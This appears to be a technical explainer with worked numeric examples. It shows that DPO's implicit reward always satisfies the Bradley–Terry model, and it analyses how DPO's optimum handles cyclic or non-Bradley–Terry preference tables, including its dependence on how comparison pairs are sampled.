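# Does direct preference optimization inherit the transitivity of the Bradley–Terry model?

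## Background: transitive preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one of the two as better. Rafailov and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, which is a second network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

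Both procedures rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives each item one score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one item beats the other. Because scores are ordered, they cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The model also excludes many preferences that contain no cycle. DPO's derivation starts from this model. Whether the quantity that DPO trains keeps these restrictions, and whether later methods remove them, depends on exactly what they are.

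### From labels to a preference table

Preference data usually come from people comparing two responses side by side. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 such comparisons. For each prompt, the researchers generated responses with two different models from a pool of 17. Three to five annotators then rated the pair on a six-point scale, which ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other and had no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most closely, discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. This filtering makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the pairs on which annotators disagreed, so the remaining data suggest more agreement than there was.

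Language models can replace human annotators. The datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar use GPT-4's judgments, and in *TaP* (2025) at least five language models judge every pairing of the selected responses to a prompt. Whether the judges are people or models, developers often reduce the result to one chosen and one rejected response before training, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes. This discards the strength of the preference.

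A single verdict of this kind is noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but a probability describes even one person's taste better than a verdict does. Training data rarely show that probability. The MultiPref dataset has four annotations per comparison, and *ResponseRank* (2025) picks one of the four at random to imitate ordinary RLHF data.

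Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, base their analysis on the probability P(y ≻ y′), the share of comparisons in the data between responses y and y′ to the same prompt that y wins. A prompt's preference table lists these probabilities for all pairs of responses. Ignoring ties, P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one because one of the two responses must win.

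The test cases are two invented tables. Each entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's response.

| Cycle example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |

| Ranked example | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 0.99 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.01 | – |

Real datasets often fill only part of such a table. HelpSteer3-Preference has two responses per prompt, which fill one cell and its mirror image. A cycle requires at least three responses, so no single prompt in that dataset could exhibit one, whatever the annotators' preferences. *TaP* compares every pair of the responses it selects, so it fills the table for those responses.

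### Transitive, strongly transitive, cyclic

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. For example, when chess players differ clearly in strength, a weaker player occasionally wins a game, but the order of strength holds over many games.

Strong transitivity also requires that A beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. *Ordering Stochastic Block Models via prior transitivity* (2026) illustrates this with a dominance hierarchy among animals, in which neighbors in rank may be almost evenly matched while a dominant adult almost always beats a young subordinate. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) expresses the condition through common opponents: the higher-ranked of two items should do at least as well as the other against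 any third item. Moderate transitivity, as Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa define it in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), requires only that A's win rate against C be at least the smaller of A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C.

The ranked example is transitive, with X first, Y second and Z last. It is not strongly transitive, because X ranks above Y but beats Z with probability 0.9, while Y beats Z with probability 0.99. This pattern can arise from reasonable judgments. Suppose Y and Z are identical except that Z contains a wrong figure. The error is easy to see side by side, so nearly everyone picks Y. X is organized differently, so the choice between X and Z depends partly on taste, and some annotators miss the error.

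Preferences form a cycle when, in a list of three or more responses, each usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member's are consistent. For example, three friends choosing a restaurant might rank the options Thai then pizza then curry, pizza then curry then Thai, and curry then Thai then pizza. Two of the three prefer Thai to pizza, two prefer pizza to curry, and two prefer curry to Thai.

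Pooling of this sort cannot produce a cycle as strong as the one in the example. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if everyone in a crowd has a fixed ranking and the same crowd judges all three pairs, the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In the example they add up to 2.4, so some annotators would have to have cyclic preferences themselves or judge different pairs by different standards. The example is a deliberately hard test, and how common cycles are in real comparisons is a separate, empirical question.

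### The Bradley–Terry model and the loop sum

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who developed it for chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In its oldest form, each item has a positive strength, and an item of strength a beats an item of strength b with probability a/(a + b), so an item with four times its opponent's strength wins with probability 4/5.

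The logarithmic form is more convenient. Define the log-odds of a comparison as

L(y, y′) = log [ P(y ≻ y′) / P(y′ ≻ y) ].

The log-odds are zero for an even contest, positive if y is the favorite, and change sign when the two responses swap places. A probability of 0.8 has log-odds of log 4, or 1.386. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that scalar scores s exist, one number per response, such that for every pair

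L(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′).

Only differences enter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

Now take any three responses and add the log-odds around the loop. Under Bradley–Terry,

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A)
= [s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one item to another is the difference between their scores. When these log-odds are added around a loop of items, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total, called the loop sum, is zero. If any loop sum in a preference table is non-zero, no assignment of scores can fit the table.

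The converse also holds. If every loop sum is zero, we can choose any response R as the zero point and define the score of each response y as its log-odds against R, s(y) = L(y, R). The loop through y, y′ and R gives L(y, y′) + L(y′, R) + L(R, y) = 0. Since L(R, y) = −L(y, R), this rearranges to L(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove both directions in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, where they call the loop sum "curl". The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who in 1955 required that odds multiply along a chain. Both directions need probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because a response that always wins has infinite log-odds, which no finite score can match.

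The proof of the converse uses only loops that pass through R, so only those need checking. *The Bradley–Terry condition is L1–testable* (2016) shows that if the loops through one item nearly balance, scores built from that item nearly reproduce the table. This approximate result matters in practice because probabilities estimated from a finite number of labels will almost never balance exactly.

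Here are the two examples:

| | First comparison | Second comparison | Closing comparison | Loop sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle example | A over B: 1.386 | B over C: 1.386 | C over A: 1.386 | 4.16 |
| Ranked example | X over Y: 0.405 | Y over Z: 4.595 | Z over X: −2.197 | 2.80 |

The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the cycle example or the ranked example. The ranked example has a clear order, but under the model its first two comparisons determine the third. Odds of 1.5 to 1 for X over Y and 99 to 1 for Y over Z imply odds of 148.5 to 1 for X over Z, which is a probability of 0.993, while the table has 0.9. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) makes the general point that the model does not allow for anything special about a particular pairing.

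The Bradley–Terry model implies strong transitivity because it places items on a line. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains, the distance on a line from the top item to the bottom one is at least as great as the distance from either of them to an item in the middle. But a strongly transitive table need not fit the model. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, all with probability 0.6, the table is strongly transitive, but its loop sum is 0.405, and Bradley–Terry would require X to beat Z with probability 0.69. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes Bradley–Terry as a special case of strong transitivity, which is in turn a special case of moderate and then of plain transitivity.

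A poor Bradley–Terry fit is therefore not evidence of cycles. In the ranked example, some scores put X, Y and Z in the right order, and only the predicted frequencies are wrong. In the cycle example, every choice of scores predicts either the wrong direction or a tie for at least one comparison.

The way developers build a dataset can guarantee that it fits Bradley–Terry well. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which the winner always comes from one source and the loser, independently, from another, for instance a strong model and a weak one. The resulting table satisfies Bradley–Terry, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the winning source's probability of producing it to the losing source's. Zero loop sums in such data follow from how the pairs were built, so they are not evidence about whether human preferences are transitive.

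### The training objective

Once a reward model has supplied a score r(x, y) for each response y to a prompt x, RLHF uses it to train the policy, π(y|x), which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The standard objective, in the form that Zhang and colleagues give, is to choose the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses to them, and the second term is likewise an average over prompts. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model from which training starts. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and it is zero only if the two distributions coincide. The number β, which some papers write as τ, sets the strength of the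 pull back towards the reference policy. Developers want such a pull because, as Lambert stresses, the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up exploiting its errors.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each half the time. A policy that produces the better response 90% of the time gains 0.4 in expected reward and has a KL divergence of 0.368 from the reference. The gain slightly exceeds the KL penalty when β = 1, but when β = 2 the penalty is 0.736 and the reference policy scores higher.

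The reward in this objective scores each response without reference to the response it is compared with. Both the objective and the Bradley–Terry fit that supplies the reward therefore use one score per response, and a method could change one without changing the other. For this reason, three questions about any preference-learning method need separate answers. First, what does it assume about its data, and in particular, do its guarantees require the true loop sums to be zero? Second, can the quantity it trains have a non-zero loop sum? Third, what does the trained model do, which in the cycle example means how often it produces A, B and C? The third answer cannot settle the first two, because any policy assigns each response a probability, and probabilities can always be ranked, with ties allowed. A cycle in the preferences can therefore never appear as a cycle in how often the model produces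 each response.

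## DPO: how the policy's log-ratio becomes a scalar reward

The final step of RLHF is to find the policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty. This problem has an exact analytical solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses to express the reward in terms of the policy. A single loss can then replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

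### From the objective to the loss

Take a single prompt x. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they form a single sum over all possible responses y:

Σ π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms then merge into one:

Σ π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) ) ].

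This resembles a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). That expression does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ),

makes it one, and changes the objective only by log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

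π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

In the earlier example, there are two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy produces each half the time, and β = 1. Then Z = (e + 1)/2 = 1.859, and the best policy produces the better response 73.1% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.231 higher than the reference policy's and its KL penalty is 0.111, so its net gain is 0.120. A policy that produces the better response 90% of the time has a net gain of only 0.032.

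For a language model, nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

In the example, the log-ratios are 0.380 and −0.620, and adding log Z = 0.620 to each gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

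L(y, y′) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ).

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes the result as "Bradley-Terry, with the policy in place of the reward model".

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy π that developers are training, and chooses π to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For pairs in which y_w won and y_l lost, the DPO loss is

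−E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts log-odds into a probability. This is the same logistic loss that trains an RLHF reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward model's output. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the reward implicitly defined by the policy, hence the name implicit reward.

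### One pair in numbers

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, where tokens are words or fragments of words. This product is usually very small, so it is easier to work with its logarithm. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −100. After some training, the policy gives them −115 and −103. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the implicit rewards are as follows.

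| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference policy | −120 | −100 |
| Log-probability, trained policy | −115 | −103 |
| Log-ratio | 5 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first response is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.69 = 0.371. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693.

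Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability, under the current scores, that the rejected response would be preferred. This probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.31 in the table. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference. If training had moved the log-probabilities to −125 and −113, both responses would have become less likely than under the reference policy, but the log-ratios of −5 and −13 would give the same loss of 0.371. Lambert points to this in a training run of the one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin between preferred and rejected responses widens while the log-probability of the preferred ones can still fall.

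With a single label, training keeps widening the difference between the implicit rewards, because the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. If many people judge the pair and 80% choose the first response, the average loss is lowest when the prediction is also 0.8. The implicit rewards then differ by log 4 ≈ 1.386 and the log-ratios by 13.86.

### Why the implicit reward is always transitive

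The implicit reward s(y) of a response y depends on the probability of y under the policy and under the reference policy, but not on the response y is compared with. DPO's predicted log-odds that y is preferred to y′ are s(y) − s(y′). For any three responses to the same prompt, adding the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first gives zero, because the scores cancel.

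This argument holds before, during and after training, for any network, any amount of data and any β. Changing the reference policy shifts each response's score by an amount specific to that response, and changing β rescales all the scores, but each response still has exactly one score. The predictions therefore always satisfy the Bradley–Terry model, which implies strong transitivity.

A preference table for n responses has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries, but n scores have only n − 1 independent differences, so scores cannot produce every possible table when there are three or more responses. With three responses, two differences determine all three comparisons, and with ten responses, nine differences determine all 45.

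The restriction comes from scoring each response separately. A larger network or more labels can make the scores more accurate, but neither adds a term that depends on the pair. Richer labels do not help either, since the version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues derive for rankings of several responses uses the same implicit reward. Even a modest network would avoid the restriction if it read both responses together and returned their log-odds directly.

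The cycle example and the ranked example both have non-zero loop sums, so no policy's implicit reward can reproduce either table. Finding the scores that minimize the loss when the comparisons form a cycle requires a separate calculation. The argument covers only responses to the same prompt, because β log Z(x) varies between prompts and doesn't cancel when the prompts differ.

DPO can thus express only preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it can express all of them. They call two reward functions equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ by the same amount for every response. Equivalent rewards predict the same preference probabilities and have the same optimal policy. The theorem is that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response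 a positive probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces it. In the two-response example, this turns the rewards 1 and 0 into 0.380 and −0.620.

The theorem allows π to be any probability distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions, so DPO in practice may cover only part of the Bradley–Terry family, but it cannot represent preferences outside that family.

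### The same optimum as reward modeling

The derivation assumed that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows in Proposition 4 that the link between DPO and RLHF holds even when preferences do not follow that model. Suppose a developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to a preference table and then finds the best policy for that reward. That policy also minimizes the DPO loss on the same comparisons, with the same β and reference policy, whether or not the table satisfies Bradley–Terry.

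To prove this, let r be any reward and π_r its optimal policy. Replacing r by β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x) in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss of π_r, so r and π_r have equal losses. Every policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy is also optimal for its own implicit reward. Suppose r is the best-fitting reward. If some other policy had a lower DPO loss than π_r, that policy's implicit reward would fit the comparisons better than r, which is a contradiction. The converse follows by the same argument. The true preference probabilities appear only as fixed weights in the loss, so the proof holds whatever they are.

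DPO uses Bradley–Terry both as an assumption about people, which guarantees that the fitted reward is the true one, and as a formula for predictions, which makes the log-odds a difference of two scores. Proposition 4 depends only on the formula. DPO and standard reward modeling fail in the same way on cyclic data, so a developer who switches from DPO back to a separate Bradley–Terry reward model still can't represent cyclic preferences.

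The proposition requires that a best-fitting reward exist. If a response wins every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so no finite score minimizes it. This is common because many datasets have one label per pair. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is then more robust than DPO, because developers regularize the reward model and it underfits, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

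Training can also stop at different distances from the shared optimum. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, using models of up to six billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. On film reviews, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. These results show a difference in optimization, not in what the two methods can express.

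### Is the transitivity trivial?

One could object that none of this is specific to DPO. Any policy's probabilities can be ranked, so an untrained model is just as transitive as one trained with DPO.

Responses can be ordered by how often a policy produces them, but that ordering doesn't predict what people prefer. DPO also assumes that β times the difference between two responses' log-ratios equals the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. This is a prediction about people, so a table of their preferences can contradict it.

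In the cycle example, a reference policy and a trained policy could both produce A, B and C a third of the time each. Those frequencies would accurately describe the trained policy's behavior, but as a preference model it would predict a probability of 0.5 for every comparison, because all three log-ratios are zero. The table has 0.8.

The even mixture may still be a good policy, even though no scalar score describes the cyclic preferences. Rafailov and colleagues mention an alternative goal, the von Neumann winner, which is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. The idea comes from the study of dueling bandits, a class of problems in which an algorithm learns from pairwise contests. The even mixture is a von Neumann winner in the cycle example. Against a policy that always answers A, for instance, it ties when it produces A, wins with probability 0.2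 when it produces B and with probability 0.8 when it produces C, which averages to 0.5.

The objection thus shows that the transitivity of a policy's output frequencies is uninformative, but DPO's predictions are still restricted. This restriction affects training, because minimizing the loss adjusts the policy until the predicted preference frequencies match the observed ones as closely as one score per response allows. It also affects anyone who later uses the implicit reward to judge new responses.

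### Log-ratio order and probability order

Ranking responses by their probability under the policy can give a different order from ranking them by log-ratio, as DPO's score does. In the worked pair, the preferred response has the higher log-ratio (5 versus −3), but the policy is e^12 (about 163,000) times as likely to produce the rejected response. Neither order can contain a cycle, and a disagreement between them is not evidence of one.

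Perfect training does not necessarily remove the disagreement. At the optimum, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one is

log π*(y_w|x) − log π*(y_l|x) = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) + L(y_w, y_l)/β.

In the worked pair, the reference policy contributes −20. If 80% of people choose the preferred response, their preference contributes 13.86. The total is −6.14, so the ideal policy still produces the rejected response about 460 times as often as the preferred one. The KL penalty preserves part of the rejected response's large initial advantage.

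Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy, which RewardBench reports for DPO models, compares log-ratios instead. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr 7B DPO reached 42%, or 54% after a correction for length. Because people often prefer longer responses, which tend to have lower probabilities, a ranking accuracy below 50% does not mean that the model learned nothing from training.

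Chen and colleagues also calculated how low the loss must fall before the probability order becomes correct. In the worked pair, the threshold is −log σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.127, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 0.88. When they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had changed order. Pythia is now an old model, but the threshold follows from the loss formula, so it applies to any model.

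The paper presents the result as a flaw in DPO but does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In its experiments, ranking accuracy and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's responses rose together early in training and later moved in opposite directions. According to DPO's derivation, the log-ratios should predict preferences, but the preferred response need not be the more probable one.

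Yang, Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (May 2026). They claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability in every pair in the dataset. The example pair with an 80% preference fails this condition, but Proposition 4 of Azar and colleagues still applies to it.

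Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whether or not their condition holds. They argue that DPO and RLHF still diverge because the DPO loss always falls as the gap in favor of the preferred response widens, so DPO's optimum lies at infinity while RLHF's is finite. This compares DPO trained on one-sided labels with RLHF given the true, finite reward. A reward model fitted to the same one-sided labels would also have an infinite optimum. If both methods receive labels in the true proportions, 80 to 20, the DPO loss reaches its minimum at a log-ratio difference of 13.86, which is also the RLHF optimum. Both methods then leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. The condition is better understood as a test of whether the optimum that DPO and RLHF share makes the preferred response the more probable one.

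Estimates of how often the condition fails differ widely. Yang and colleagues report that it fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues had earlier calculated the same quantity for Zephyr 7B DPO, and their median over a range of β implies a failure rate of about 1%. The models and data differ, but much of the discrepancy probably comes from the scale of the rewards. Chen and colleagues calculated log-odds from the proportion of raters who preferred each response, and nearly unanimous pairs have very large log-odds. In Yang and colleagues' data, the reward difference divided by β averages only 0.20, so the average reward difference is 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 0.02 means that the better response is preferred 50.5% of the time, which is implausibly low for pairs already sorted into better and worse. The rewards are therefore probably not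 on the log-odds scale, and 45.5% is probably too high. If the reference policy's gaps are roughly normally distributed, with the standard deviation of 46.69 that Yang and colleagues report, a typical preference of 80% would lower the failure rate to about a third.

A poor reference policy is still a practical problem. Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged one by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20% of the data. With this reference policy, DPO won 16.8% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, while their method, constrained preference optimization, won 22.5%. With an undamaged reference policy and a different automated judge, the gap was much smaller: DPO won 24.6% and their method won 25.2%. Their method keeps DPO's log-ratio as the score and only requires the preferred response to lead by a larger margin, so its advantage does not come from a richer model of preferences.

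## DPO trained on comparisons that form a cycle

No policy's implicit reward can reproduce the cycle example, but the DPO loss still has a minimum whenever all preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. At that minimum, the implicit rewards correctly predict each response's average win rate against opponents drawn from μ, the distribution from which developers sample responses to compare. This average depends on μ, so when preferences form a cycle, the choice of μ can decide which response DPO ranks first.

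### What the minimum matches

Take one prompt and draw both responses of every comparison independently from μ, which gives each response a positive probability. Write P(y ≻ y′) for the true preference probability and Q(y ≻ y′) = σ(s(y) − s(y′)) for the one that the implicit rewards s predict. Averaged over many labels, the loss on a pair is

−P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q).

Its derivative with respect to s(y) is Q − P. Raising the score of y therefore reduces the loss on pairs where the model underestimates y and increases it on pairs where the model overestimates y. At the minimum these effects cancel. Adding them up over all opponents, weighted by how often each one appears, gives one condition for every response y:

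Σ μ(y′) Q(y ≻ y′) = Σ μ(y′) P(y ≻ y′),

where the sums run over all responses y′. The right side is the average win rate of y, and the left side is the average win rate that the scores predict. The sums include the case in which both draws produce y itself, but this adds the same amount to both sides because P and Q are then both one half. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive this condition for DPO without assuming that preferences follow Bradley–Terry. The loss is convex in the scores, so scores that satisfy the condition minimize it, and they are unique up to an added constant.

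The condition also implies that DPO ranks responses by average win rate. Let W(t) = Σ μ(y′) σ(t − s(y′)) be the predicted average win rate of a response with score t. W is the same function for every response, because all responses are compared with responses drawn from the same μ, and it increases with t. Since W(s(y)) must equal the observed average win rate of y, a response with a higher average win rate has a higher score.

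In voting theory this is the Borda rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the equivalent result for Bradley–Terry reward models when the labels depend on something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity, and credits Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results in 2014. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that the exact correspondence requires unlimited comparisons and a reward function that can take any form. Real training uses sparse comparisons and a network that shares parameters across prompts, so it can only approximate the Borda order.

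The ranking result also requires the two draws to be independent. In the ranked example, if developers compare X with Y and Y with Z equally often but never compare X with Z, Y wins 69.5% of its comparisons and X wins 60%. DPO nevertheless puts X first, because two score differences can fit two comparisons exactly and X beats Y. Each response's predicted number of wins still equals its observed number, but X and Y no longer face the same opponents, so their win rates are not comparable.

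### The cycle example under two sampling distributions

If A, B and C each make up a third of the draws, each has an average win rate of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5. The optimal scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts 0.5 for every comparison. Its loss on comparisons between different responses is 0.693, the same as before training. A model that could set the log-odds of each pair separately would reach 0.500, the lowest possible average loss when 80% of labels agree.

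Equal implicit rewards mean that the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy is the same for every answer. Since each policy's probabilities must sum to one, the two policies are equal. A good compromise would be the even mixture of A, B and C, which wins at least half the time against any policy, but DPO reaches it here only if the reference policy already is that mixture. If the reference policy produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, training on evenly sampled comparisons leaves those probabilities unchanged, and a policy that always answers C would beat the trained policy 62% of the time.

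Now suppose the comparisons come from that reference policy, so that μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). People's preferences are the same as before.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of draws | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average win rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Optimal implicit reward | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained policy, β = 1 | 57.1% | 11.5% | 31.4% |
| Trained policy, β = 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.004% | 98.0% |

DPO now ranks C first, A second and B last. C ranks high because it beats A, the most common opponent, and B ranks low because it loses to A. If B were the most common response, A would rank first, and if C were the most common, B would. Any of the three can rank first, even though they all have the same win rates in the preference table.

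These scores predict that people prefer C to B 73% of the time, but people actually prefer B 80% of the time. Minimizing the loss produces this error because only a seventh of the comparisons between different responses are between B and C. In the other six sevenths, the model predicts that people choose the preferred response 62% of the time, while the actual rate is 80%.

The optimal implicit rewards don't depend on β, but how far the policy moves from the reference policy does, because the log-ratios are the implicit rewards divided by β. At β = 0.1, a score difference of 0.5 between C and A becomes a log-ratio difference of 5, which multiplies the odds of C against A by about 150. The resulting policy answers C almost every time, and a policy that always answers B would beat it 79% of the time.

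Chance differences in the labels can have a similar effect even when the pairs are sampled evenly. When scores are nearly equal, a difference in average win rate produces a score difference about four times as large, because the slope of σ at zero is 1/4. If C's observed win rate exceeded A's by three percentage points, their scores would differ by about 0.12. At β = 0.1, this would multiply the odds of C against A by 3.3. The result that the policy stays at the reference therefore holds in the limit of many labels, and a small dataset could give a noticeably different policy.

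### How sampling changes the order without a cycle

Chen, He and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every μ if and only if the preference table satisfies Bradley–Terry, so sampling matters for a much larger class of preferences than cyclic ones. If the table satisfies Bradley–Terry, the true scores fit every pair, and changing how often each pair appears does not change the optimum. Conversely, suppose the same scores were optimal for every μ. For a μ that puts nearly all its weight on two responses, win-rate matching forces the scores to predict the win rate between those two almost exactly. This holds for every pair, so the scores must fit the whole table. Collecting more labels from the same μ therefore cannot remove the dependence on sampling.

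The ranked example illustrates this. Under even sampling the average win rates are 0.667 for X, 0.630 for Y and 0.203 for Z, so DPO learns the right order, with inaccurate frequencies:

| | True probability | DPO's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Y over Z | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| X over Z | 0.90 | 0.95 |

X does slightly worse against Y than it should and slightly better against Z, and the two errors cancel in its average.

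If Z makes up more than about 53% of the draws, however, Y overtakes X. With μ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the average win rates are 0.760 for X and 0.774 for Y. X still beats both other responses in direct comparison, but Y beats Z by more than X does, and most comparisons are now against Z. Such a μ is plausible in the earlier interpretation, where Z is a copy of Y with a wrong figure, because a weak model might produce the wrong figure more often than not. DPO would then favor Y over X because the weak model makes this mistake so often.

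Strong transitivity rules out such reversals. In a strongly transitive table, a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high whatever the mixture of opponents. Chen, He and colleagues prove that the order is preserved for IPO, a later method that relies on the same win rates. DPO's order can therefore be reliable even when the table violates Bradley–Terry, and only the sizes of the score differences depend on μ.

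### The nearest Bradley–Terry table

Pukdee and colleagues describe the optimum for the table as a whole, whereas win-rate matching describes it response by response. The average loss on a pair is the entropy of the labels, which no prediction can reduce, plus the KL divergence from the true preference probability to the predicted one. Minimizing the loss therefore means choosing, from all tables that satisfy Bradley–Terry, the one with the smallest average KL divergence from the true table, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Statisticians call this a KL projection.

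This result holds for any choice of pairs, including designs in which the two draws are not independent. In the evenly sampled cycle example, the nearest Bradley–Terry table has 0.5 everywhere, and the KL divergence from 0.8 to 0.5 is 0.193, which equals the gap between the losses of 0.693 and 0.500. Projection also explains the effect of sampling, since changing the sampling weights leaves the target table the same but changes which Bradley–Terry table is nearest to it.

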